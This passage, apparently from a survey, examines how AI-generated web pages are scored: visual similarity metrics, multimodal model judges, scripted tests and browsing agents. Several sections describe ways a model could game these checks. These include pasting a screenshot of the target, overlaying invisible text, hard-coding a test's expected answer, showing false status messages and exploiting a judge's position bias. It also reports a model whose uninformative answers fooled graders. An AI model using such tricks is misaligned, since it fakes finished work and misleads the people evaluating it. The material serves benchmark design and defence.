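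They then fitted a logistic regression on half the pages to predict the winner from the differences in the five scores. On the other half, it was right 79.9% of the time. The weights were 0.76 for position, 0.74 for block match, 0.49 for CLIP, 0.35 for colour and −0.35 for text. The negative weight means that, when the other scores were equal, people tended to prefer the page whose text matched less well.

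Si and colleagues explain the text score's negative weight by saying that people judge layout, colour and whether content is present, and don't read closely. For this reason, they argue that human ratings should not be the only standard. Another possible explanation is that the text score covers only matched blocks, so a page that reproduces three of twenty lines perfectly scores 1 for text. The negative weight may partly correct for such pages. The heavy weight on block match may be partly due to raters being instructed to check for missing or extra content before layout and style.

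The 79.9% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because raters preferred the baseline in only about 22% of all comparisons. If fitting and testing each used 435 comparisons with a clear winner, which is the natural reading of the paper, always predicting that the baseline would lose would have been right about 75% of the time. The raters also didn't agree strongly with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.46.

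The measures worked better for ranking methods than for judging single pages. Without the text score, the regression's predicted win rates had a correlation of 0.975 with the raters' results across the ten methods, although half the rated pages were also used to set the weights.

In a separate test, raters saw originals beside GPT-4V's copies without knowing which was which, and preferred the copy in 64% of cases. Agreement among raters was low (kappa 0.26), so this is weak evidence that the copies were better, but it does show that closeness to a reference is not the same as good design.

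### Where scores stand in 2026

Design2Code no longer separates the best models. Yang and colleagues say that current models score close to its ceiling, so they collected 100 harder designs, including magazine pages, posters and slides, some with text that wraps around a curved picture. Each model worked as an agent that could render its page and revise it:

| Model | Squared pixel error (lower is better) | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | DINOv2 |
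|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.039 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.041 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.050 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.090 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Every score improved when the agents could also use a second multimodal model to locate elements and list differences between the pictures. With this help, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.79 on SSIM and 0.09 on LPIPS. Yang and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6 Astra only on vector graphics, where it beat all the others.

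Claude Opus 4.8 came last in this table but had the highest visual score of the 15 models that Dou and colleagues ran on Vision2Web (59.1 out of 100, against 51.3 for GPT-5.4). In that benchmark, models build whole websites with several pages, and the scorer uses model judges. The two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a model's visual ranking on one benchmark does little to predict its ranking on another.

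Some newer benchmarks combine several measures into one number. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *1D-Bench*, published in February, use 204 designs from the e-commerce company Alibaba. The model receives a picture and an exported design file that may contain errors, and has to write a React project that looks like the picture. The similarity score is:

image = 0.8 × e^(−LPIPS) + 0.1 × SSIM + 0.1 × pixel similarity

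score = 0.5 × image + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × layout

Completeness is the share of the reference's elements that the program finds in the new screenshot, with partial credit for uncertain matches. The program locates text by text recognition and other elements by searching for a matching patch of pixels. Layout measures how far each element is from its reference position relative to the element's own size, so a small button has to be placed more accurately than a large banner. This is stricter than Si and colleagues' position score, which divides the distance by the size of the page.

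LPIPS accounts for 40% of the total, though the exponential reduces its effect. Claude Opus 4.8's LPIPS of 0.46 in the table above becomes 0.63, and GLM-5.3-Flash's 0.15 becomes 0.86. Unlike block match, completeness averages over only the reference's elements, so invented text doesn't lower the completeness score.

Xu and colleagues multiply the average similarity by the share of projects that build and render, and in the first round this second factor did most to separate the leading models:

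| Model | Similarity, first round | Rendered, first round | Final score, first round | Final score after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 | 100.0% | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 90.9% | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 | 63.6% | 49.8 | 79.1 |

After revisions, the three are within 1.3 points of one another. To compare the score with human judgment, Xu and colleagues asked 20 annotators to compare pairs of altered pages based on 50 designs. Preferences rose with the difference in score, but the paper plots this relationship without reporting how often the annotators agreed with the score. The alterations, such as swapped elements and slightly wrong style values, were also artificial, so the result may not apply to the mistakes models make.

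### What a single window size hides

These scores usually describe a page at one window size. In a study published in August 2026, Guo and colleagues tested other sizes. They had eight generators reproduce 60 designs from two existing benchmarks. They kept 254 of the 480 pages and opened each in nine combinations of browser and device, three of them on phones. Two annotators compared the Chrome on Windows version of each page with the other eight versions, 2,032 pairs in all, and agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95).

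The failure rates come from 203 of these pages, since the rest were used to test a detection tool. Of the 203 generated pages, 139 (68%) had at least one fault, compared with 24 of 60 pages written by people (40%). The human-written pages came from only one of the two benchmarks, and 74 of the 95 generated pages based on that benchmark failed (78%). Nearly all the faults came from the change of device, with 67.5% of generated pages failing only across devices and 1% only across browsers.

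Visual fidelity gave little warning of this:

| Generator | CLIP | SSIM | Block match | Pages with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct prompt | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 43 of 43 |
| DCGen (a research system) with GPT-5.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 26 of 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct prompt | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 14 of 33 |
| v0 (a commercial tool) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 5 of 19 |

The most common cause, in 46% of the failing pages, was a missing or misused line of HTML:

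```html
<meta name="viewport" content="width=device-width, initial-scale=1">
```

The viewport meta tag makes a phone's browser lay the page out for the phone's own width. Without it, the browser lays the page out for a desktop-sized window, typically about 980 pixels wide, and shrinks the result to fit. The reference basket also lacks this tag, so on a phone it would fill only about a third of the screen's width, in tiny type. The tag changes nothing on a desktop, so a benchmark that takes desktop screenshots can't reward a model for including it.

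The counts for individual generators are small, and the filtering may have affected the rates. Guo and colleagues removed blank and broken pages, but also layouts that rely on collapsible menus, a standard way of adapting a page to a phone. The generators also worked from a picture of the desktop page, which doesn't show how the page should look on a small screen.

A benchmark can catch many of these faults by opening the page at more than one width. *RefCraft* measures each page at 1280, 768 and 390 pixels and also tests it with abnormal content. Adding screenshots does not always improve detection, though. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to detect the faults from the DOM and basic facts about each device, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85, but adding screenshots lowered it to 0.78. Their own rule-based detector, which used both the DOM and the screenshots,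 scored 0.90.

### Loopholes

A model optimised for one of these scores is rewarded mainly for getting large shapes and background colours right, and can neglect the rest. CLIP rewards little else, and SSIM and pixel error average over the whole image, so a wide banner counts far more than the price beneath it.

Omitting small text has little effect on visual similarity scores. If a legal notice takes up 2% of a page's text area, leaving it out lowers block match only to 0.99. The text, position and colour scores don't change, because they cover only matched blocks, and the CLIP score doesn't reflect the words. Omitting one of 20 lines of text on a page that also has pictures lowers Xu and colleagues' score by roughly 0.01, apart from a slight change in the image term.

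Block match can give a higher score to a page that looks less like the reference, because it adds up the areas of matched blocks on both pages without checking that the blocks in each pair are the same size. In the earlier example, doubling the area of the two correct blocks on the generated page raises the score from 320/390 (0.82) to 480/550 (0.87), even though those blocks are now the wrong size and the missing block has not been added.

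The most extreme shortcut is to paste in a picture of the reference. An agent that has the target file in its working folder needs only one line:

```html
<img src="target.png">
```

A page that consists only of a screenshot of the reference, pasted in at the right size, gets perfect scores on pixel error, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP. It can also score well on measures that rely on text recognition, because the program reads the words from the picture. But the page has no working buttons, and its text can't be selected or read aloud. A search found no documented cases of a model doing this, so the loophole is inferred from how the metrics work. It matters more when developers train models on such scores. *ScreenCoder* (2025) builds its reward from block match, text and position, and Dou and colleagues give pixel comparison 60% of the reward when the task is to reproduce a page.

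Si and colleagues find text by recolouring it, which gives some protection against pasted pictures. A pasted picture contains no HTML text to recolour, so block match should be zero. A model could get around this by laying invisible text over the picture, since recolouring would make that text detectable.

Yang and colleagues forbid both tricks in their instructions. Text must be real and opaque and appear exactly once, and agents may not crop or screenshot the reference. The researchers supply the illustrations as separate files without saying where each belongs. They ban embedded pictures in vector graphics.

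A model can ignore instructions, so a benchmark should also enforce its rules. The benchmark can delete the reference file before rendering, reject any image that covers most of the page, and check that the visible words exist as text in the DOM. It can also open the page at phone width, where real text wraps but the words in a pasted picture shrink or run off the screen.

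## Multimodal models as judges of screenshots

Visual fidelity scores require a reference image, which a request such as "build a book review page" doesn't include. A multimodal model can judge a screenshot without one. Unlike SSIM or CLIP, it can also read the text on the page, apply criteria specific to the request and explain its verdict. Its reliability depends on the evidence it receives and on what it detects.

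### How a judge reaches a verdict

A benchmark sends the judge a prompt containing the request, the criteria and some evidence about the page. In *WebMMU* (2025), GPT-4o compares a mockup with the page that a model built from it. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) gives its judges the source code and a screenshot of the page at first load. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) supplies the code and three screenshots, taken before, during and after a scripted interaction.

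| Benchmark | Evidence | Criteria | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebMMU* | Mockup and rendered page | Layout, spacing, alignment | 1 to 5 for each |
| *WebDevJudge* | Request, code, first screenshot | 13 criteria on function, appearance, code quality and interaction | 1 to 5 for each |
| *ArtifactsBench* | Request, full answer with code, three screenshots | A ten-item checklist for each task | Up to 10 for each |

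A judge can score pages separately or compare two at a time. Separate scoring requires a stable standard, because a 4 has to mean the same thing for every page. In a pairwise comparison, the judge only has to decide which page is better. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the judge scores both pages on all 13 criteria in one answer, and software adds up the scores. A page wins if its total is more than one point higher. Otherwise, the pages tie.

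Li and colleagues also tried a rubric tree, a list of about 30 yes-or-no tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for each request. The tests cover the intention of the request, the static elements that should be visible, and the dynamic behaviour. When the judge scores one page, the result is a weighted sum of the three pass rates, divided here by 6 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 × intention + 3 × static + 2 × dynamic) / 6

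Variant C of the basket has a Remove button that does nothing and a total that never changes. Its rubric might have four dynamic tests: changing the quantity, updating the total, removing the product and leaving a note. Variant C would pass two of them and everything else in the rubric, so a judge that makes no mistakes would give it (1 + 3 + 1) / 6, or 0.83. If none of the four interactions worked, the page could still score 0.67. A page would get the same score if everything worked but two thirds of the visible elements were missing.

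### Public votes and expert labels

Researchers need human verdicts to measure a judge's accuracy. WebDev Arena, a public website, collects them on a large scale by asking users to choose between two models' pages for the same request. Li and colleagues started from 10,501 of these votes and checked a sample of 100 by having two experts use each pair of pages and choose between them.

| Comparison | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties excluded |
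|---|---|---|
| Experts with the public vote | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Experts with each other, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts with each other, human-written rubric (50 pairs) | 92.0% | 95.5% |

The public votes match the expert labels poorly, but without a rubric the experts did not agree very well with each other either. Much of the disagreement comes from deciding when two pages are equally good. Li and colleagues also blame voters' differing standards, the lack of a second opinion on each vote, and the site's "both bad" option, which can hide a difference between two flawed pages.

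Noisy votes can still produce a sound ranking. Suppose careful judges would prefer one model's pages 60% of the time, but 30% of voters choose at random. The model wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57% of the votes. Over 1,000 votes the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the better model still comes out clearly ahead. A bias that voters share does not average out. If most voters decided on looks without pressing any buttons, extra votes would only give a more precise estimate of which model's pages they think look better.

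For the final benchmark, Li and colleagues removed duplicate requests, then unsafe, vague and barely interactive ones, and then pages that failed to load. They sampled 700 of the remaining 1,713 pairs, and manual checks reduced these to 654. Two of the paper's authors used the pages and then labelled the pairs, with generated rubrics as a guide. Their instructions put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was mainly about design. They preferred the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and called 109 ties. They agreed on 89.7% of a subset that both labelled.

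The rubrics made the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Two people who follow the same checklist will tend to agree even if it omits something users care about. The labels also reflect very few people's views, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### How often judges matched the experts

Li and colleagues tested 17 models as judges. The table shows how often some of them matched the expert labels:

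| Judge | Scoring pages separately | Comparing pairs | Comparing pairs, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 84.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (text only) | 45.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Always choosing the second page would have matched 42% of the labels. GPT-4.1 did much better, but was still 14 points behind people. The paper doesn't explain how the human score was measured, so the exact gap is uncertain.

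Ties account for much of the disagreement between GPT-4.1 and the experts. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 460 of the 654 pairs (70.3%) and on 455 of the 545 pairs in which they saw a clear winner (83.5%), so it matched them on only 5 of the 109 ties. It declared a winner in the other 104, which make up more than half of its 194 errors. The scoring rule probably contributes, since two totals built from 13 scores will rarely fall within a point of each other.

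The form of the instructions made little difference to pairwise verdicts. Asking GPT-4.1 for the winner without giving it criteria produced 68.7% agreement. The yes-or-no rubric helped a good deal with separate scoring. Using it instead of the five-point scales raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's agreement from 53.4% to 73.4%, excluding ties. Some of that gain may come from giving the judge the same checklist the experts used.

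Having an agent operate the page did not solve the problem either. UI-TARS-1.5, a browsing agent, tested each page against the rubric and matched 60.6% of the labels, about the same as GPT-4.1 when it scored pages separately. One reason is that the agent sometimes failed to carry out actions that the page supported, as a companion test called WebDevJudge-Unit showed. Combining the agent's findings with GPT-4.1's rubric scores raised agreement only from 65.0% to 66.2%.

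### What the screenshot adds to the code

Li and colleagues repeated the pairwise comparisons with part of the evidence removed:

| Judge | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

For GPT-4.1, these figures correspond to 396 matching verdicts with the screenshots alone, 455 with the code alone and 460 with both. Adding the screenshots to the code produced five more matches, while adding the code to the screenshots produced 64 more. When GPT-4.1 scored pages separately, adding the screenshot to the code reduced agreement from 62.7% to 60.9%. A judge that receives both may therefore be relying mainly on the code, even if the benchmark describes it as a judge of appearance.

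The test's design favours code. The judges saw only the first screen, the researchers had selected requests that involve several interactions, and the experts had prioritised function. A screenshot would probably matter more for a poster. But most applications need to do something after they load, and faults like variant C's dead button are visible in the code but not in the first screenshot.

A judge that reads code can also err by crediting a function that looks relevant without testing whether it works when the page runs.

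### Why *ArtifactsBench* reports higher agreement

*ArtifactsBench* contains 1,825 tasks, including games, web applications, simulations and vector graphics. To test multimodal models as judges, several front-end engineers scored six models' answers to 280 of the tasks without knowing the judges' scores. Their median rating served as the human score. Agreement is the share of answer pairs, 15 per task, that a judge and the engineers put in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement of the judges tested, at 90.95%.

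On WebDevJudge, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts in 65.7% of pairs, so a better model can't explain the 25-point difference. Ties explain part of it, since excluding them raises Gemini's agreement with the experts to 76.7%, and the *ArtifactsBench* paper mentions no tie verdict in its definition of agreement.

The choice of models probably explains more. Average scores on the full benchmark range from 26 to 57 out of 100, and pairs are easy to judge when one answer is much better than the other. If three of the six answers to a task are good and three are poor, nine of the 15 possible pairs contain one of each. A judge that gets these nine right and guesses the other six will be right about 12 times out of 15, or 80%, even if it can't tell one good page from another.

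The tasks also differ. *ArtifactsBench* includes static graphics, which a screenshot shows completely, while Li and colleagues kept only interactive requests. And its judge receives more evidence:

| Evidence given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement with engineers |
|---|---|
| Answer with code, no pictures | 79.1% |
| Pictures only | 74.9% |
| Answer and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| Answer and several screenshots | 90.95% |

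Here, too, the code helps the judge more than the pictures do, but adding pictures to the code helps far more than it did on WebDevJudge. The exact gain is uncertain because the first two rows and the last two come from separate tables in the paper, which give different figures for Qwen2.5-VL-72B without pictures (61.8% and 72.4%). In the table with the higher figure, adding a single screenshot lowered Qwen's agreement to 68.1%, so a weaker model may not benefit from pictures at all.

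The paper's headline figure of 94.4% measures something else, namely how closely the benchmark's ranking of models matches WebDev Arena's:

consistency = 1 − total difference in rank / largest possible total difference

Two rankings of 12 models can differ by at most 72 places in total, so if they differ by four, their consistency is 1 − 4/72, or 94.4%. A judge can score highly without accurate verdicts on individual pages, because errors that favour different models can cancel out. The comparison uses public votes as its standard, so it can't reveal a bias that the judge shares with voters.

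Three screenshots still cover very little of an application's behaviour. *ArtifactsBench* acknowledges that they may miss faults in long or complicated interactions, and suggests checking DOM changes or analysing video instead.

### Scoring a page against a mockup

WebMMU gives a less flattering picture of absolute scores. PhD students and researchers rated 100 pages that models had built from mockups, and the benchmark compares their ratings with GPT-4o's:

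| Aspect | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Spacing | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Alignment | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Spearman correlation compares the order of the ratings, and Pearson correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line. At a Pearson correlation of 0.50, the judge's scores account for a quarter of the variation in people's scores. *WebMMU* attributes the moderate correlations to the subjectivity of the task and treats them as support for the judge. Such correlations may be high enough for comparing averages over hundreds of pages, but they are too low for deciding whether a single page is acceptable.

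The same benchmark reports 91% accuracy for its judge of code edits. That figure seems to come from experts who reviewed the judge's verdicts and reasons. This is an easier test than matching verdicts that experts reached independently, because a reviewer may accept a plausible verdict they would not have reached on their own.

### Order, wording and shared mistakes

Li and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the two pages, then swapped the pages and asked again. When asked simply for the winner, the judges often changed their minds:

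| Judge | Same verdict both times | Favoured whichever page came first | Favoured whichever page came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |

Despite this bias, swapping the pages changed the overall agreement rate by at most 1.5 points, because the expert labels favour the first and second pages about equally often. The inconsistent verdicts were not concentrated among pairs the experts rated as ties, so equal quality between pages does not fully explain them.

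A common remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. With the 13 criteria, this lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 70.3% to 68.3%, since many of the pairs recorded as ties had a clear winner. It removes the advantage of a favourable position, so it may still be worth using when fairness between models matters more than the agreement rate.

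Judges also take requirements too literally. One rubric called for a row of stars to rate "Demonstration", and the page had an equivalent row labelled "Presentation". The human evaluators accepted it, but a model judge and the browsing agent both rejected it, although they were instructed to accept equivalent features. In a similar case, GPT-4.1 recognised the equivalence but DeepSeek-R1 did not. The paper doesn't report how often this mistake occurs. The mistake resembles the false fails of source similarity, but the judge is matching words in a requirement instead of code in a reference.

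A second judge provides only a limited check on the first. In Li and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, the models generally agreed with one another more than 75% of the time, but none agreed with the experts more than about 70% of the time. The models must therefore share many of their mistakes, probably including their reluctance to call ties. *ArtifactsBench* treats its two judges' similar rankings as a sign of robustness, but shared mistakes could also produce similar rankings.

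### Visual errors in current models

These results come from models released by 2025, and newer models are likely to do better. Tests of visual perception from late 2026 give some idea of the errors that remain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly on each of four tries.

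| Model | Correct on a single try, all questions | All 16 answers correct, vision questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 42.0% |

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A model that judges screenshots has to locate and count things accurately, for instance to check whether a label belongs to the field beside it or whether a shop shows all 12 products. Models also had recurring trouble with objects that overlap or are partly hidden, as when a menu covers part of a page.

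More reasoning did little to correct these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A higher effort setting is therefore unlikely to help much if a judge has misread the screenshot.

Small error rates also add up over a checklist. If a judge is right about each item 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every item on a ten-item checklist right only 74% of the time.

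Kelly and colleagues did not test the judging of web pages, and they deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. Their breakdown of errors also comes from a model judge, Claude Fable 5.2, although a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Other recent tests give a mixed picture:

- *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that eight models all failed 16% of its 2,876 visual items in every one of three runs. That was before it added GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 skills tested.
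- *HumanVQA* (2026) is more encouraging. Of 518 items that at least 85% of people answered correctly, nine or more of the 11 strong models missed only two.
- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of failures to perception, and the largest single cause was missing a decisive visual cue (21%). When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which is further evidence against relying on a panel of judges.

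### How to win over a judge

Polishing an interface's appearance is the easiest way to score well with a judge that receives only the first screen. Giving the judge access to the code reduces this problem, but the scoring criteria can bring it back. The rubric formula gives static elements more weight than behaviour, even though the experts' instructions put function first.

The sample checklist in *ArtifactsBench*, a template for the others, awards up to 10 of its 100 points for eye-catching extras, at three points each. It also includes criteria for whether the page responds to clicks within 100 milliseconds and whether transitions last 300 to 500 milliseconds. Three screenshots can't show either, so the judge has to infer the timing from the code. A style rule that specifies a 400-millisecond transition could earn credit even if the transition never runs. Longer answers also tend to score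 higher on this benchmark, which may reflect either better work or a judge that rewards length.

Anyone who controls the order of the pages can exploit position bias. Suppose two models are equally good, GPT-4.1 is the judge, and the benchmark always shows the same model second. If the judge behaves as it did when asked only to pick the winner, and there are no ties, that model will win about 57% of comparisons. Randomising the order removes this advantage on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

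A page can also display a false message about its own state. After a click, the basket might display "Note saved" without storing anything. A judge that compares screenshots from before and after the click would find the expected change. No source here measures how often this deceives judges of web pages, but model-based graders have accepted uninformative answers in other tasks. The GLM-V Team (2025) found in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* that a model in early training experiments had learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some graders gave it high marks. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that deliberately altered images can also inflate a multimodal judge's scores. Their tests covered image quality and safety, not web pages.

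Reading the code may show that the basket's message is false. A more direct check is to reload the page and see whether the note is still there.

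## Running the page: builds, scripted tests and browsing agents

Reloading the basket to see whether a note was saved is an execution check. The simplest execution checks only load a page, while the most thorough take it through a planned series of states. More thorough checks find more faults, but they depend on more software and models, which introduce their own errors.

### Whether the page builds and loads

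A page passes a build check if its project compiles and a browser can open it without errors. *WebGen-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to write websites, reports separately the share of sites that render without errors and the share that pass interactive checks, such as clicking a button or submitting a form.

A server can return a success response while the browser shows a blank page. Li and colleagues therefore checked both the server's response and a screenshot when they selected pages for WebDevJudge. These checks removed 747 of 2,460 pairs, although some of the pages may have failed only because the test environment lacked libraries they needed.

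All four variants of the basket load without errors, so they all pass a build check. Pages written by real models can also load without working properly. On the 201 scientific web applications in *I-WebGenBench*, models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, but they struggled to make the pages respond coherently. In *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), where models wrote websites from text descriptions, Qwen3-32B scored 56 out of 100 for building and running but only 6.5 for implementing the functions described.

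Benchmark designers also have to decide how to score a site that doesn't fully load. Lei and colleagues give a site zero for function and appearance if it doesn't build at all. If only some components fail to appear, the function score covers just the components that the tester can reach. A difficult component that never appears could therefore lower the function score less than one that appears but works badly, though its absence would lower the site's score for running.

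### Scripted tests

A scripted test performs fixed actions in a browser and compares the result with an expected value. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FrontendBench*, use this method to score 148 tasks. Their scripts rely on Puppeteer, which controls the browser, and Jest, which compares the results. A test of the basket's total in this style could look like this:

```js
test("the total follows the quantity", async () => {
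  await page.$eval("#qty", box => {
    box.value = 3;
    box.dispatchEvent(new Event("change"));
  });
  const total = await page.$eval("#total", el => el.textContent);
  expect(total).toBe("24.00");
});
```

The script sets the quantity to 3, triggers the event that normally follows a change, and checks that the total is 24.00. The reference basket passes, and variant C fails because its total is still 16.00. Variant B passes despite its squeezed layout because the script doesn't check layout.

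Scripts can also try inputs that a casual tester would skip. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks was to build a page that converts text to Base64, an encoding that uses 64 common characters. The generated page handled English but failed on Chinese, because the browser function it used accepts only a limited range of characters. It passed five of seven tests but scored zero, because a page must pass every test to earn its single point.

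A script's weakness is that it depends on element names. Variant A works perfectly, but it has no element called `qty`, so the script above stops with an error before testing anything. Zhu and colleagues avoid such false failures by specifying the names of important elements in each request. That makes the requests unlike those of ordinary users and tells the model which elements the tests are likely to use.

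To find out how accurate the scripts are, the researchers had experienced developers open and judge four models' pages. The scripts and the developers agreed on 90.5% of the verdicts. The published pass rates and agreement rates also make it possible to work out the number of errors in each direction:

| Model | Passed by scripts | Passed by people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
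| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 118 | 2 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 111 | 100 | 13 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 101 | 5 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 123 | 124 | 5 | 6 |

Scripts and people agree well across the four models together, with a kappa of about 0.75, but the errors don't affect all models equally. By the scripts' results, DeepSeek-R1 passed seven more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while people passed Gemini on 18 more tasks than DeepSeek-R1. Some of DeepSeek-R1's false passes may be pages that worked but looked wrong, since the developers also required a page to look sound. For Gemini, agreement was lowest on the simplest static pages, at only 5 of 9. These pages have little to operate, so the tests presumably check details such as the size and colour of elements, which can easily differ from the script on a sound page.

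The agreement rate may also be somewhat inflated, because Zhu and colleagues compared the scripts' verdicts with human ones, corrected the requests and tests that caused disagreements, and repeated this until agreement was high. Tasks that had not gone through this process would probably produce more errors.

A page can pass a script by hard-coding the expected answer. One of the published tests concerns a page of financial products. It requires eight product cards at first, two after the user selects "Funds", and eight again after the user selects "All". It only counts the cards, so a page that displayed any two products under "Funds" would pass, even if both were insurance policies. The basket test has the same weakness:

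```js
get("qty").onchange = e => {
  get("total").textContent = e.target.value === "3" ? "24.00" : "16.00"; };
```

This version passes the test, but its total is wrong for every quantity except 2 and 3. A script that picked a random quantity each time and calculated the right total would nearly always catch the error. This example is deduced from how the tests work, and Zhu and colleagues report no model doing this. A model could do it more easily if it had access to the tests.

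### A browsing agent with expected results

A browsing agent can look for the quantity box as a person would, so the request doesn't have to name any elements. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent called WebVoyager to test websites that models write from 101 requests. Each of the 647 test cases has an operation and an expected result. For a skill-sharing site, one operation is to search for a user with a particular skill, and the results should show users who have it.

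The agent carries out the operation, reviews its actions and screenshots, and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. It must give a verdict even if it runs out of steps. The best combination of model and coding tool that Lu and colleagues tested in 2025 satisfied 27.8% of the cases. They estimate that a person would need nearly 11 hours to work through all the cases once, at a cost of about $378.

*Asuka-Bench* (2026) describes this approach as more flexible and closer to human testing than scripts. The agent should accept variant A and reject variant C if the test cases cover the total and the Remove button. Each case covers only one operation and its immediate result, so the agent can miss faults that show up later or elsewhere on the site. It can also miss anything that never appears on the screen.

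The agent's own mistakes are a larger problem. Li and colleagues measured them with WebDevJudge-Unit, a set of 502 test cases on pages built from 105 requests. Annotators used the pages and found that 279 of the operations worked as expected and 223 did not. The researchers then compared UI-TARS-1.5, the browsing agent from their main experiment, with two models that only read the code:

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Faulty cases accepted | Sound cases rejected |
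|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% | 42 of 223 | 83 of 279 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 97 of 223 | 28 of 279 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% | 114 of 223 | 18 of 279 |

(The counts in the last two columns follow from the percentages.)

The agent and GPT-4.1 are equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. The agent tends to report its own failures as faults in the page, while GPT-4.1 tends to accept code as working without having run it.

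Li and colleagues also combined the agent with the model. They used the model's verdicts on a page's purpose and visible elements, and counted each interactive requirement as passed if either the agent or the model accepted it. In the main benchmark, this raised agreement with the experts by little more than a point for both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1.

The WebDevJudge-Unit figures suggest why the gain was small. If the errors of UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 are independent, accepting a case when either one accepts it would approve 97% of the sound cases, but also 54% of the faulty ones. Requiring both to accept would approve only 8% of the faulty cases, but reject 37% of the sound ones. Overall accuracy would be about 74% under the first rule and 76% under the second, compared with 75% for either evaluator alone. To do much better, a benchmark would need further evidence about the cases on which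 the two disagree.

Another way to limit agent error is to use only pages the agent can handle. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) includes only pages on which its agent completed every planned action, which left 103 pages and 871 actions. If the agent fails on a model's copy of one of these pages, the failure is more likely to come from the copy. However, this selection may exclude the unusual controls that are hardest to build. UI-TARS-1.5 dates from 2025, and current agents probably fail less often.

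### An agent that writes its own tests

Lei and colleagues combine a browsing agent with test code. Their judge is Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and controls a real browser. It evaluates a website in four stages:

1. A model turns the request into a checklist of tasks, expected results and points. Nobody can add or change criteria after this stage.
2. The agent opens the site and works through the checklist by clicking, typing, scrolling and following links. It saves screenshots, copies of the DOM and error messages.
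3. The agent writes JavaScript tests for each item. If a test fails, it reads the site's code to find out why and tries again.
4. The agent scores each item and has to support the score with a screenshot, a test result or an error message. The benchmark discards any score without such evidence.

In the third stage, the agent can change how a test finds an element but not what the test requires. On variant A, it could replace `#qty` with `input[type=number]`, but the test would still have to require a total of 24.00. The new selector prevents the false fail that a fixed script would produce. The agent makes this second attempt only when a test fails, so the procedure is better at correcting false fails than false passes.

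There is no single pass mark. The benchmark divides each item's points by the maximum to get a fraction *r*, and combines the *n* items with a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores heavily:

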